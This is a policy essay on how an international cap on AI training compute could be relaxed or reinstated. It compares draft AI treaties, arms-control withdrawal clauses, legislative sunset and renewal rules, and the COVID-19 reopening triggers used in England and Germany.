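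The default therefore favours ending the limits. Finke wants the parties to agree on the conditions so that these are neither too lax nor too strict, but requiring agreement does not balance the two sides if one of them gets what it wants when talks fail. He suggests that the consent of some subset of signatories might be enough to move to the next phase. This would help if a smaller state held out, but probably not if the United States or China did. He also does not say what happens when the two extra years run out.

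The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has a different default. Article X required a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to end it immediately, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could likewise keep the cap at its current level until the parties adopt conditions for raising it, although a state that wanted to keep the cap forever would then gain from blocking agreement. That seems the better risk to accept in an agreement about possible human extinction, provided that a government has some way to leave if the deadlock never ends.

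The length of notice matters for the same reason. Finke bases the four-month period on a scenario in which an outside state starts to build a data centre big enough for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began could resume training before the outsider caught up. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed. The calculation is much less useful for judging whether four months would protect the signatories that stay. A departing great power may already have its data centres, and the others would have only four months to persuade it to remain or prepare for what it might train.

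### A draft with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has campaigned for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The agreement would have unlimited duration, and its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would stay until someone with the authority to change it did so. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist when the agreement begins, because many of them were trained above the main limit and anyone can download the weights of some of them.

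The United States and China hold most of the power as the first members of an Executive Council, which can admit others and makes all active decisions by consensus. A technical body under a director-general proposes changes to the thresholds, and either country can veto them. The director-general can also change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the council approves it.

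This arrangement resists premature relaxation well, since neither power can raise the cap without the other. Once they have raised it, though, the same veto makes it harder to lower again. Suppose they raise the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP and the technical body then finds that models of that size are dangerous. The director-general can bring back the old cap for a month, but after that either country can restore the higher one by refusing to approve the change. Reinstating the old cap for longer therefore requires both countries' approval, whereas either one could have kept it in place by vetoing the increase.

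Another article is a stronger check because it requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility for every training run above 10²² FLOP, and either side may refuse. If both countries kept this rule after raising the cap, each could still stop the other's large runs one at a time. That makes the draft more reversible in practice than it appears from its voting rules. The rule also lets each government block the other's safe projects, which could lead to retaliation and endanger the agreement.

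An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, divided these powers differently. Its council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could change the thresholds by majority vote if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. The quorum was ten, so six votes could be enough. No single country could block either reinstating the limits or relaxing them. If the agency reviewing a proposed training run did not respond within 30 days, the run was approved. The later draft requires active consent for each run, which is safer if inspectors are overworked or their governments are in a dispute.

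The later version of the agreement is also harder to amend without the two leading powers. The earlier treaty let any party propose an amendment, and one rejection could defeat it. Under the later version, other countries may recommend amendments, but only the Executive Council can adopt them. All parties attend a review conference every three years. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the technical body can test new models to update the training thresholds. The council would therefore receive evidence about whether the cap is still appropriate, but it would not have to act on that evidence.

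The technical body can also permit particular activities, such as safety evaluations or medical applications, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. A government could relax the restrictions this way without raising the cap for everyone. Finke's scheme has no such exemption. Adding one would be useful, because a wind-down could then begin with training runs whose purpose inspectors understand well.

Leaving is much harder than under Finke's proposal. A country must give 12 months' notice and cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Once it leaves, it loses its vote on the limits, but the remaining parties may still impose sanctions, or use military force as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

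It is doubtful whether the United States or China would obey such a clause. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger arrangements that the draft leaves out. Each power could install switches that let it permanently shut down the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either arrangement would constrain a great power that decided to leave, but governments would have to trust their rivals with part of their economies.

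### Does this draft have an exit plan?

In their explanation of the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt. They say these "may include" years of success in solving problems in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The conditions may also include a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft's article on duration sets no test for ending the agreement.

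They also sketch six steps by which the world might reach an agreement and eventually leave it. The first four build trust and put the restrictions in place. The fifth is to solve the problems of superintelligence, and the sixth, which gets a single sentence, is to implement the solutions safely. They call the sequence hypothetical, so it would be unfair to read it as a timetable, but they give much more attention to imposing the restrictions than to lifting them.

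Supporters of the AI Futures Project's Plan A have objected that the draft lacks an exit plan. Its defenders answer that the governing body can relax the rules once developers produce credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They think people who know more should decide what a convincing case looks like, and that inventing the criteria today would give a false impression of precision.

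The draft does have a procedure for relaxing the limits, as its defenders say, but the critics have a better point about where the evidence would come from. If the halt also stops researchers from building and studying stronger systems, it may slow the work that is supposed to justify ending it. A record of success on today's models might be weak evidence about superintelligence. Permits for larger safety experiments could help, but the council would have to grant them before it had the evidence those experiments were meant to provide.

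This reflects a disagreement about how much useful safety research people can get from AI systems more capable than today's before those systems become uncontrollable. People who expect a lot will want to start relaxing the limits early, in small steps with experiments at each one, while people who expect very little will see the early steps as the main danger. The wording of an agreement can't settle this, and the two sides would probably write different conditions for relaxation even if they agreed on every other article.

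Rodriguez and Cox write that Plan A would keep the whole process reversible during a cautious decade of work on alignment. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is "only half of a deal" because it details how to make the use of computing power visible to governments but lacks actual decision procedures. Scher and colleagues' draft names the people who decide but leaves open the standard they would apply. Plan A describes the process in much more detail, but according to this criticism it does not settle who could authorise the next step if the US and Chinese governments disagreed about it.

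### Pauses by companies and campaigners' conditions

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for AI companies that is much narrower than a treaty. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other companies, which pause related work. The companies analyse the problem, put safeguards in place, and resume the paused work only after reaching specified safety thresholds. The scheme can operate through voluntary commitments, a contract between companies, a shared auditor, or a law.

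In this scheme, the condition for resuming is clearly tied to the reason for stopping. If a model failed because it could help someone make a weapon, testers can check whether the new safeguards prevent that. This is an advantage over a worldwide compute cap, which covers many dangers at once and so requires many kinds of evidence before anyone can safely raise it. But tests may miss a danger, and companies that agree with each other to stop work may break competition law, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledge.

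PauseAI's condition for ending a pause is that developers be able to build provably safe AI. This test could be very accurate if the proof covered everything that matters, but a proof guarantees only the properties people have managed to define, and nobody has a complete mathematical definition of safe behaviour. Finke reports that many people in AI development treat provable safety as unattainable. If they are right, a pause with this condition would never end in practice, and its supporters should openly tell that to governments considering it.

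The October 2025 statement on superintelligence says the prohibition should not end before there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. The second condition gives a say to people who would bear the risk but have no voice on an expert council. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met, or how. A government could poll its own citizens, but it is unclear whether Americans' support would count towards lifting a prohibition in China, or how long support would have to last. The statement also does not say that meeting both conditions is enough, so a government could accept that they had been met and still refuse to lift the prohibition.

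*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years, then building a stable international system of oversight, and only later developing transformative AI under control. The 20 years would give governments time to create institutions. But the passage of 20 years would not prove that those institutions work, so the plan still needs a separate test for moving to the next stage.

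Nearly all these proposals have the same weakness as the superintelligence statement. They list conditions that must be met before development resumes, but don't promise that it will resume once they are met. Finke says that none of his technical examples would be enough alone, and asks AI companies to turn their current minimum conditions for releasing a model into sufficient ones. A promise to resume would reassure governments that fear a permanent ban. It would also be dangerous if the drafters had overlooked a risk, which is a good reason to attach it to one small increase in the cap rather than to the end of the whole agreement.

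### What arms control offers

Finke surveyed eight agreements or groups of agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most deal mainly with what happens when one country wants to leave. The terms below come from the treaty texts and correct two errors in his survey, which says that the NPT's notice period is six months and that Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty after 24 years.

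| Treaty and year of signing | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, or later if nobody gave notice in time | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934; the treaty ended for all parties in 1936 |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many parties do not recognise it |
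| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | No party has left |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for five | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, renewable for up to five | Three months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2016 | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three years | The United States gave notice in 2019 and 2025 |

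The clauses on "extraordinary events" let the country that wants to leave decide whether such events justify leaving. The United States cited the threat of attacks from terrorists and rogue states when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. North Korea justified its own withdrawal by citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Other governments could reject these reasons, but the clauses gave them no way to stop either country from leaving. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement, a government could as easily cite a rival's suspected data centre or a sudden advance in algorithms.

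Under the Washington treaty, by contrast, no country had to give a reason for leaving, but one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone. This prevents disputes over whether a reason is good enough, but lets the least committed party decide how long the limits last. It would be a poor model for AI, since the remaining countries might still want to restrain one another after the first had left.

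Some of the treaties in the table have ended, but none because the parties had certified that the danger was over. More research does not make nuclear weapons safe, so the drafters had little reason to define when the danger would be over. An AI cap that is meant to end when safety improves needs a clause that defines how much improvement is enough, which these treaties did not need.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which is outside Finke's survey, comes closer. It eased sanctions in steps, one of which was to come after eight years or when inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever happened first. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, if a participant reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could then restore the sanctions by vetoing continued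 relief, and no other member could block their return.

An AI agreement could copy this rule. If the director-general lowered the cap in an emergency, it would stay lowered until both the United States and China voted to raise it. One country could then keep the restriction in place, whereas under the present draft one country can end it after 30 days. Countries could still refuse to recognize the restriction, as happened with Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to accept that they were back in force.

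## Do expiry dates and renewal votes bring emergency measures to an end?

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters assemble a majority to keep it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. Colonial legislatures and the early Congresses relied heavily on temporary statutes, as Gersen shows in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), and Congress still passes many of them.

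A country could set different rules for extending a one-year cap on training runs. Under *automatic lapse*, the cap's supporters must pass a new law to keep it. Under *simple renewal*, the original law lets a single vote extend the cap for another year, usually on a text that nobody can amend. Under *renewal after a compulsory review*, that vote cannot take place until a named body has reported on whether the country still needs the cap. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, has proposed a fourth arrangement, in which each renewal needs a larger majority than the last.

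An expiry date is not tied to the level of danger, unlike the measured infection thresholds Germany used during COVID-19. It only forces a decision about whether to renew the measure, so its value depends on whether anyone takes that decision seriously.

### A duty to review that Congress ignored

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 relies mainly on review by Congress. Every six months, each chamber must meet to consider a vote on whether a declared emergency should end. The Act sets no consequence if they don't, and for more than 40 years neither chamber held such a vote. Emergencies also expire after a year, but the president alone can renew them by publishing a notice. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later.

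Under the original National Emergencies Act, both chambers of Congress could vote to end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of procedure in 1983, and since 1985 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency over the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds it needed. Congress first ended an emergency under the act in April 2023, when it terminated the COVID-19 emergency a month before the administration planned to. A law journal blog at Temple University calls the wider pattern the "exit problem", in which the rules specify who can declare an emergency and how, but give much less detail about how it ends.

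### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman set out his rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), as part of a plan for the aftermath of terrorist attacks. The executive could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue it for two or three months, and after that the required majority would rise every two months until it reached 80%. If the first vote lasts two months and every member votes, the votes needed in the US Congress are as follows.

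| Period | Majority required | Senate (100 seats) | House (435 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | – | – |
| Next two months | More than half | 51 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 | 261 |
| Next two months | 70% | 70 | 305 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 80 | 348 |

Under Ackerman's proposal, a government could act quickly after an attack, but could keep its special powers only as long as nearly everyone, including most of the opposition, still saw an emergency. After about six and a half months, 21 senators or 88 representatives could end the emergency. A government that wanted to keep its powers for two years would have to win 12 votes, nine of which would require 80% support.

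South Africa's constitution has a milder version. The National Assembly can first extend a state of emergency by a majority of its members, but each later extension needs 60%. Strict renewal rules do little if the government has an easier power available. In March 2020, the government responded to COVID-19 by declaring a state of disaster instead, under a statute that let a minister extend it every month without a parliamentary vote, and it lasted two years.

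### How Congress handled its expiring surveillance powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. Congress repeatedly extended the other two, on roving wiretaps and business records. They lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress restored them in a law that also ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not restore them, although agencies could keep using them in investigations that had begun earlier.

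For most of these provisions, the sunset clause only delayed permanent adoption by four years. It had more effect on the business records power, because by 2015 Edward Snowden had revealed how the government was using that power, and the approaching deadline gave critics a chance to demand changes.

The other major case, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, is still unresolved. It lets intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners overseas without a warrant, even when an American is at the other end. Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it for several years at a time in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 the House blocked a five-year extension and then an 18-month one in a single night before agreeing to a ten-day one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Banner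 and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that on 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal, in a bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, and that on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up that bill.

According to Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination*, Congress had been close to a three-year deal until President Trump announced that he would install Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, as director of national intelligence. Democrats then refused their support. On 11 June a three-week extension failed in the House by 198 to 218, and the law lapsed the next day.

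Surveillance under Section 702 of FISA continued after the law lapsed. Every year a special court approves certifications that set the scope of collection, and the law allows collection to continue until they expire (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The court approved the latest in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he argued that companies might start refusing to comply. By early December Congress had still not restored the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority could reform it.

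Members were also debating renewal without some of the most important evidence. The court's March opinion reportedly objected to FBI search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals. Federal law gave the administration until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary. Two senators complained in late October that it had done neither, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. A compulsory review is of little use to legislators if the government can withhold the findings until after they vote.

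Ackerman's rule would have ended most of these powers years earlier. The House renewed section 702 with 72% of the vote in 2012, 61% in 2018 and 65% in 2024, and it approved the 2006 PATRIOT Act renewal with 59%. None of these votes met his final threshold of 80%. Members might have voted differently if a small minority could have ended the powers, but the votes fell well short, by 8 to 21 percentage points.

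### Temporary laws in Britain

The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law in November 1974, eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings, which killed 21 people. It allowed the police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. It would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it, which Parliament did. A replacement in 1976 required renewal every year. The 1984 Act kept the annual vote and limited the law's life to five years, but the 1989 Act dropped that limit. In 2001, the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced these temporary laws, 26 years after the first one passed.

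Ministers let one part, the exclusion power, lapse in 1998, when the Northern Ireland peace process had made it harder to defend. For most of the period, though, MPs held a short debate each year on an order they couldn't amend, and the government won the vote.

After September 2001, Parliament authorised the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, again subject to renewal. The country's highest court ruled in December 2004 that this detention violated human rights, and the government replaced it with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. Parliament renewed the orders every year until it replaced them in 2011. So a court ruling rather than a renewal vote forced the largest change in these powers.

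Australia's experience was similar. In 2003 its parliament gave the domestic intelligence agency special powers to question and detain people, with an expiry date three years later. A parliamentary committee then recommended another limited term, but the government chose a longer one of ten years. In a 2012 study of Australia's anti-terrorism sunset clauses, Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams found little evidence that the clauses had led to serious review.

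Most of the temporary provisions in the Coronavirus Act 2020 expired on schedule, two years after the Act received royal assent on 25 March 2020. Every six months the House of Commons had to vote on whether to keep them, and it did so by 330 to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal count in October 2021. Ministers ended some of the powers early. But the main lockdown rules in England were made under a 1984 public health law, so a vote against renewal would have left them in place.

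These votes also show a gap in Ackerman's rule. The majority in September 2020 was 93% of those voting but only 51% of the 650 MPs, so whether a renewal passes an 80% test can depend on how the rule counts members who don't vote.

### Why some measures ended and others did not

People could see the pandemic ending as vaccination spread and deaths fell, but terrorism has no such visible end. A year without attacks can mean that the danger has passed or that the special powers are working, and few ministers want to take responsibility for testing which. A compute cap would raise the same problem, so renewal votes on it are likely to become routine unless the law specifies what evidence the legislature must have, including tests of models more capable than those the cap allows the public to use.

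Measures also survive when the government has another legal basis for them. The US Export Administration Act lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force by declaring national emergencies and renewing them every year, until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. A sunset on an AI law would likewise have very little effect if the Commerce Department could impose the same restriction by letter, as it did in June 2026.

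*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a more general explanation. In its model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators could accept the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one lapsed. The merits of the temporary measure matter much less than one would expect. Applied to AI, this means that legislators who fear unrestricted training will renew even a badly designed cap, while those comfortable with it may let a good one expire. This is also a reason to loosen in stages, because legislators can accept ending a cap if a working system of inspections and licences would remain in its place.

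The evidence on what sunset clauses achieve when they work is mixed. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that in US states the clauses work best when legislators believe the threat of expiry and must actively choose renewal. Clauses that apply to whole agencies bring the most consistent gains, though these vary considerably between states. Kysar (2011) finds that temporary laws tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, contrary to a common argument for them. Both could be right, since a deadline makes legislators return to a subject but does not give them new information about it. Sofia Ranchordás has therefore argued for treating temporary laws as experiments, with the evaluation planned from the start.

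### The ratchet and the deadlock

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never quite to the size it would otherwise have been. People get used to the new powers, and officials and interest groups that benefit from them resist their removal. One of his examples is a 1917 US law on trading with the enemy, which survived the First World War and which President Roosevelt used in 1933 to close the country's banks.

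*After the sunset* argues that temporary legislation can keep affecting how people behave after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. An AI developer might similarly keep isolating its training runs more strictly after the rule requiring it expires.

Higgs regards what remains of emergency measures as a loss of liberty, and it often is. But the law Roosevelt used in 1933 was also a power kept in reserve, which let him act within days without waiting for Congress. A reversible wind-down deliberately keeps some capacity in place, and its drafters should decide openly what stays (inspectors, a register of chips, the power to issue an order) and what goes.

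Matthew Barnett raised a similar worry about AI in 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. This could happen through an openly indefinite ban, regulation so strict that it works like a ban, or a temporary pause that governments keep extending. His example of the last route is Germany, which suspended seven of its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and then closed them permanently.

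Barnett thinks governments would extend an AI pause almost by default. A condition that demands proof of safety, like PauseAI's, might go unmet for decades, especially if the worry is that a system might hide its intentions. Each year of pause also raises the expected jump in capability when it ends, known as overhang, which gives governments another reason to extend it. Enforcement would also have to cover more people over time. Barnett calculates that even if a ban on producing hardware made computation eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade, and more and more people would then own machines worth inspecting. He argues that an indefinite pause might eventually require something close to a worldwide police state.

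His historical cases are weaker than this reasoning. Germany had already decided in the early 2000s to phase out nuclear power and had only recently postponed the closures, so in 2011 it returned to an older policy. He also cites the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as a pause that governments later made into a lasting ban. It did lead to a treaty in 1963, but only after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 and both superpowers resumed testing. A government relying on the moratorium would have faced its unexpected collapse long before it had reason to worry that the pause would become permanent.

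Protective measures also lapse when hardly anyone wants them to. From 2007 the US government inspected chemical plants for vulnerability to terrorist attacks, under a programme that Congress had to renew periodically. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. One senator objected to passing the extension quickly, the Senate left for its summer recess, and the programme expired. Inspectors lost their authority over some 3,200 high-risk sites, and two years later Congress still had not restored it. Unlike section 702, this law had no provision for continuing the work after the expiry date.

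The balance between endless renewal and accidental lapse may be different for AI measures than for security powers. Intelligence agencies campaign to renew their own powers, while most people under surveillance don't know they are being watched. A compute cap would restrict a few very rich companies that know exactly what it costs them and would lobby hard for it to expire. Workers who fear for their jobs might lobby to keep it, as Barnett expects. Still, a cap would have better-organised opponents than most of the powers Higgs studied, so its drafters should worry at least as much about premature lapse as about endless renewal.

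### Expiry and review clauses in AI law

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires several reviews but sets no expiry date for its main obligations. The European Commission must consider each year whether to amend the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. It must also report on the act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that.

The act also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal, if it gives new, objective and detailed reasons. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is the closest thing in the act to an emergency measure, but the act sets no date or condition for lifting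 the restriction.

One clause does have an expiry date. The Commission's power to change the 10²⁵ threshold lasts for five years, but it renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects at least three months before the term ends. An objection would end the Commission's power to adjust the threshold, but the threshold itself would remain.

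The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) has a true sunset clause, under which its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year.

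The programme expires, but the ban on releasing a system without taking part in it does not. Read literally, the text would then forbid every new release, although a court would probably treat the ban as having lapsed too. More seriously, the expiry date applies to the part that a government would most want to keep. The testers are standby capacity, and without them Congress would know less about whether it needed to bring a restriction back. A draft in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) likewise puts its sunset section in a subtitle on federal agencies' own AI officers.

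The Senate bill also makes its threshold hard to change in either direction, since a new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the low end of the estimates given earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 2,000 in seven years. A system that needed 10²⁶ operations when the law passed could need fewer than 10²³ when the programme ended, far below the threshold. *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker want Congress to make major statutes temporary so that it has to update them. But seven years is much too long to wait to update a threshold set in FLOP.

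### Who should relax a restriction, and who should bring it back?

An order against a single model should lapse automatically, perhaps after 30 days, unless the agency publishes its evidence and renews it. A longer restriction should need a vote in the legislature. Officials have little reason to end an emergency order promptly, and a mistaken lapse does relatively little harm because they can issue another order. The American control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened it, but the Commerce Department would have had to publish its evidence to extend the control past 30 days.

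An international cap, by contrast, should continue by default, since persuading the United States and China to agree a second time could take years. Finke's fixed five-year term would end the cap if the parties disagreed about renewing it. The end of section 702 strengthens the case against a fixed term, because the disagreement that finally ended the law was over an appointment and had little to do with foreign surveillance. A grace period after expiry would reduce the problem, but it would also weaken the deadline. Congress had a nine-month grace period for section 702 and had used almost six months of it by early December without reaching an agreement.

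A cap that continues by default could last forever, as Matthew Barnett warns. To make this less likely, each review should end in a vote on one specific, small increase in the cap. Governments that vote against it should have to state what evidence would change their minds. They could still refuse every time, so the agreement also needs a lawful way out.

The renewal vote should be kept separate from other legislation. Congress has tied the renewal of section 702 to provisions on a digital currency and may also tie it to the defence budget, whereas Britain's Coronavirus Act prescribed the exact motion that MPs had to consider. Legislators should also be able to keep one part of a measure and drop another. Ackerman's proposal to require rising majorities for renewal would suit intrusive monitoring and limits on research, which burden many people and may become more intrusive over time. It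 would be a poor fit for a cap on the largest training runs, because after half a year opponents would need to persuade only 21 senators to block renewal.

There should also be a default for when a required report is missing or inspectors are obstructed. A power should lapse if the government that wants to keep it withholds the report, and a cap should stay in place if a country that wants to escape it obstructs the inspectors.

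Reinstatement should need fewer consents than relaxation. A model trained during a mistaken relaxation may be impossible to recall, whereas a mistaken reinstatement mostly causes delay. Cautious governments would also agree more readily to an increase if they knew they could reverse it. A ten-member council, for example, might require eight votes to raise the cap, three to restore the previous level for 60 days, and six to keep it there for longer. A worried minority could then stop new training quickly but not block it indefinitely.

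With only two members, as in the MIRI draft, requiring fewer consents lets one country act alone. The rule from the Iran deal would then let that country keep the lower cap in place indefinitely. A compromise would let either country restore the lower cap for 60 days. The cap would stay longer only if an independent technical panel confirmed the danger, and both countries would then have to agree to raise it again. Either country could still use its 60 days to interrupt a rival's training run at a damaging moment, so the lower cap should bind both countries, and neither should be able to invoke the same evidence twice.

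## What did the lifting of COVID-19 restrictions show about stages and triggers?

Governments loosened and reimposed emergency restrictions more often during the COVID-19 pandemic than in any other recent crisis, and researchers measured much of what followed. In spring 2021, England and Germany took almost opposite approaches. English ministers decided on each relaxation after checking four tests they had published in advance. In Germany, a federal statute reimposed and lifted restrictions automatically, based on a daily infection figure.

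### England's roadmap

The UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), which appeared on 22 February, laid out four steps for leaving England's third lockdown. Schools would reopen on 8 March. Shops, gyms and outdoor dining would follow no earlier than 12 April, and indoor restaurants and cinemas no earlier than 17 May. From 21 June at the earliest, nightclubs would reopen and ministers hoped to remove all legal limits on social contact. Before each step, the government had to be satisfied that:

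1. the vaccination programme was continuing successfully;
2. vaccines were sufficiently effective at reducing hospital admissions and deaths;
3. infection rates did not risk a surge in admissions that would put unsustainable pressure on the National Health Service;
4. new variants of the virus had not fundamentally changed its assessment of the risks.

The steps had to be at least five weeks apart. The government expected the effect of each step to take about four weeks to show in the data, and it promised the public and businesses a week's notice of the next. If one step was delayed, the later ones moved back too, so ministers could not make up lost time by shortening a stage.

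Steps 2 and 3 went ahead on their earliest dates. By then the Delta variant, which spread much faster than earlier ones, had reached Britain. Public Health England classed it as a variant of concern on 7 May, but ministers confirmed Step 3 three days later. In mid-June Delta accounted for over 90% of cases, according to the UK government's *Oral statement on easing of coronavirus restrictions*. Cases had reached about 8,000 a day and were rising by 64% a week, and hospital admissions were rising by 50% a week (Government Business' *Restrictions remain as vaccination programme accelerated*). The COVID-19 Taskforce's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), a paper for ministers, concluded that the four tests "have not all been met", and ministers postponed Step 4 by four weeks, to 19 July.

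The government used the delay to reduce the danger. 10 Downing Street (2021) announced that people over 40 could get their second dose after eight weeks, sooner than before. *Step 4 of the Roadmap to go ahead on Monday 19 July* (nen.press) reports that clinics gave nearly 7 million doses during the delay. Public Health England estimated that one dose prevented 80% of hospital admissions with Delta and two doses prevented 96%, so a second dose cut a person's risk of admission from 20% of an unvaccinated person's risk to 4%. Waiting four weeks without the extra doses would have achieved far less.

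By 12 July there were more than 30,000 cases a day, according to the UK government's *PM statement at coronavirus press conference* (2021), roughly four times as many as when ministers had ordered the delay. Ministers nevertheless judged that the tests were now met. The third test concerned pressure on hospitals, and vaccination had weakened the link between infections and admissions, so a rise in cases did not necessarily mean that the test was failed. But none of the four tests contained a number, so nobody outside government could work out in advance how many admissions would count as unsustainable, or check afterwards whether ministers had applied the same standard in June and July.

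Ministers also had no rule for reimposing restrictions. In the June statement reproduced by Rebecca Harris (2021), a Conservative MP, Prime Minister Boris Johnson described the progress he wanted as "cautious but irreversible". The long intervals between steps therefore mattered more, because the government's main response to bad news would be to delay the next step. But it kept some measures in reserve after 19 July and had to use them within five months.

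### Germany's emergency brake

In March 2021, Germany's federal and state governments agreed that districts would close again once infections passed a certain level. Several states applied the agreement loosely or not at all, so the federal parliament wrote it into law. This "emergency brake" took effect on 23 April and expired on 30 June, according to the Bundestag's research service.

The law relied on the seven-day incidence, the number of new infections reported per 100,000 residents over the past seven days. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, published this figure daily for each district. If it exceeded 100 for three consecutive days, extra restrictions began two days later. If it then stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days, the restrictions ended two days later. Saturdays counted as working days, while Sundays and public holidays neither counted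 toward the five days nor interrupted the series.

If a district was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, restrictions began on Friday. If it later fell below 100 on a Wednesday and stayed there, the fifth working day was the following Monday, and the restrictions ended that Wednesday. A district that hovered between 95 and 105 might never complete either series, and would keep the rules it already had. The law prevented rapid switching by requiring a longer wait before relaxation, whereas a two-threshold rule would require infections to fall to a lower level.

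Above an incidence of 100, a household could meet only one other person, and most people had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Under the text sent to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, non-essential shops could still receive customers by appointment until the incidence passed 150. Schools had to stop teaching in person when it passed 165.

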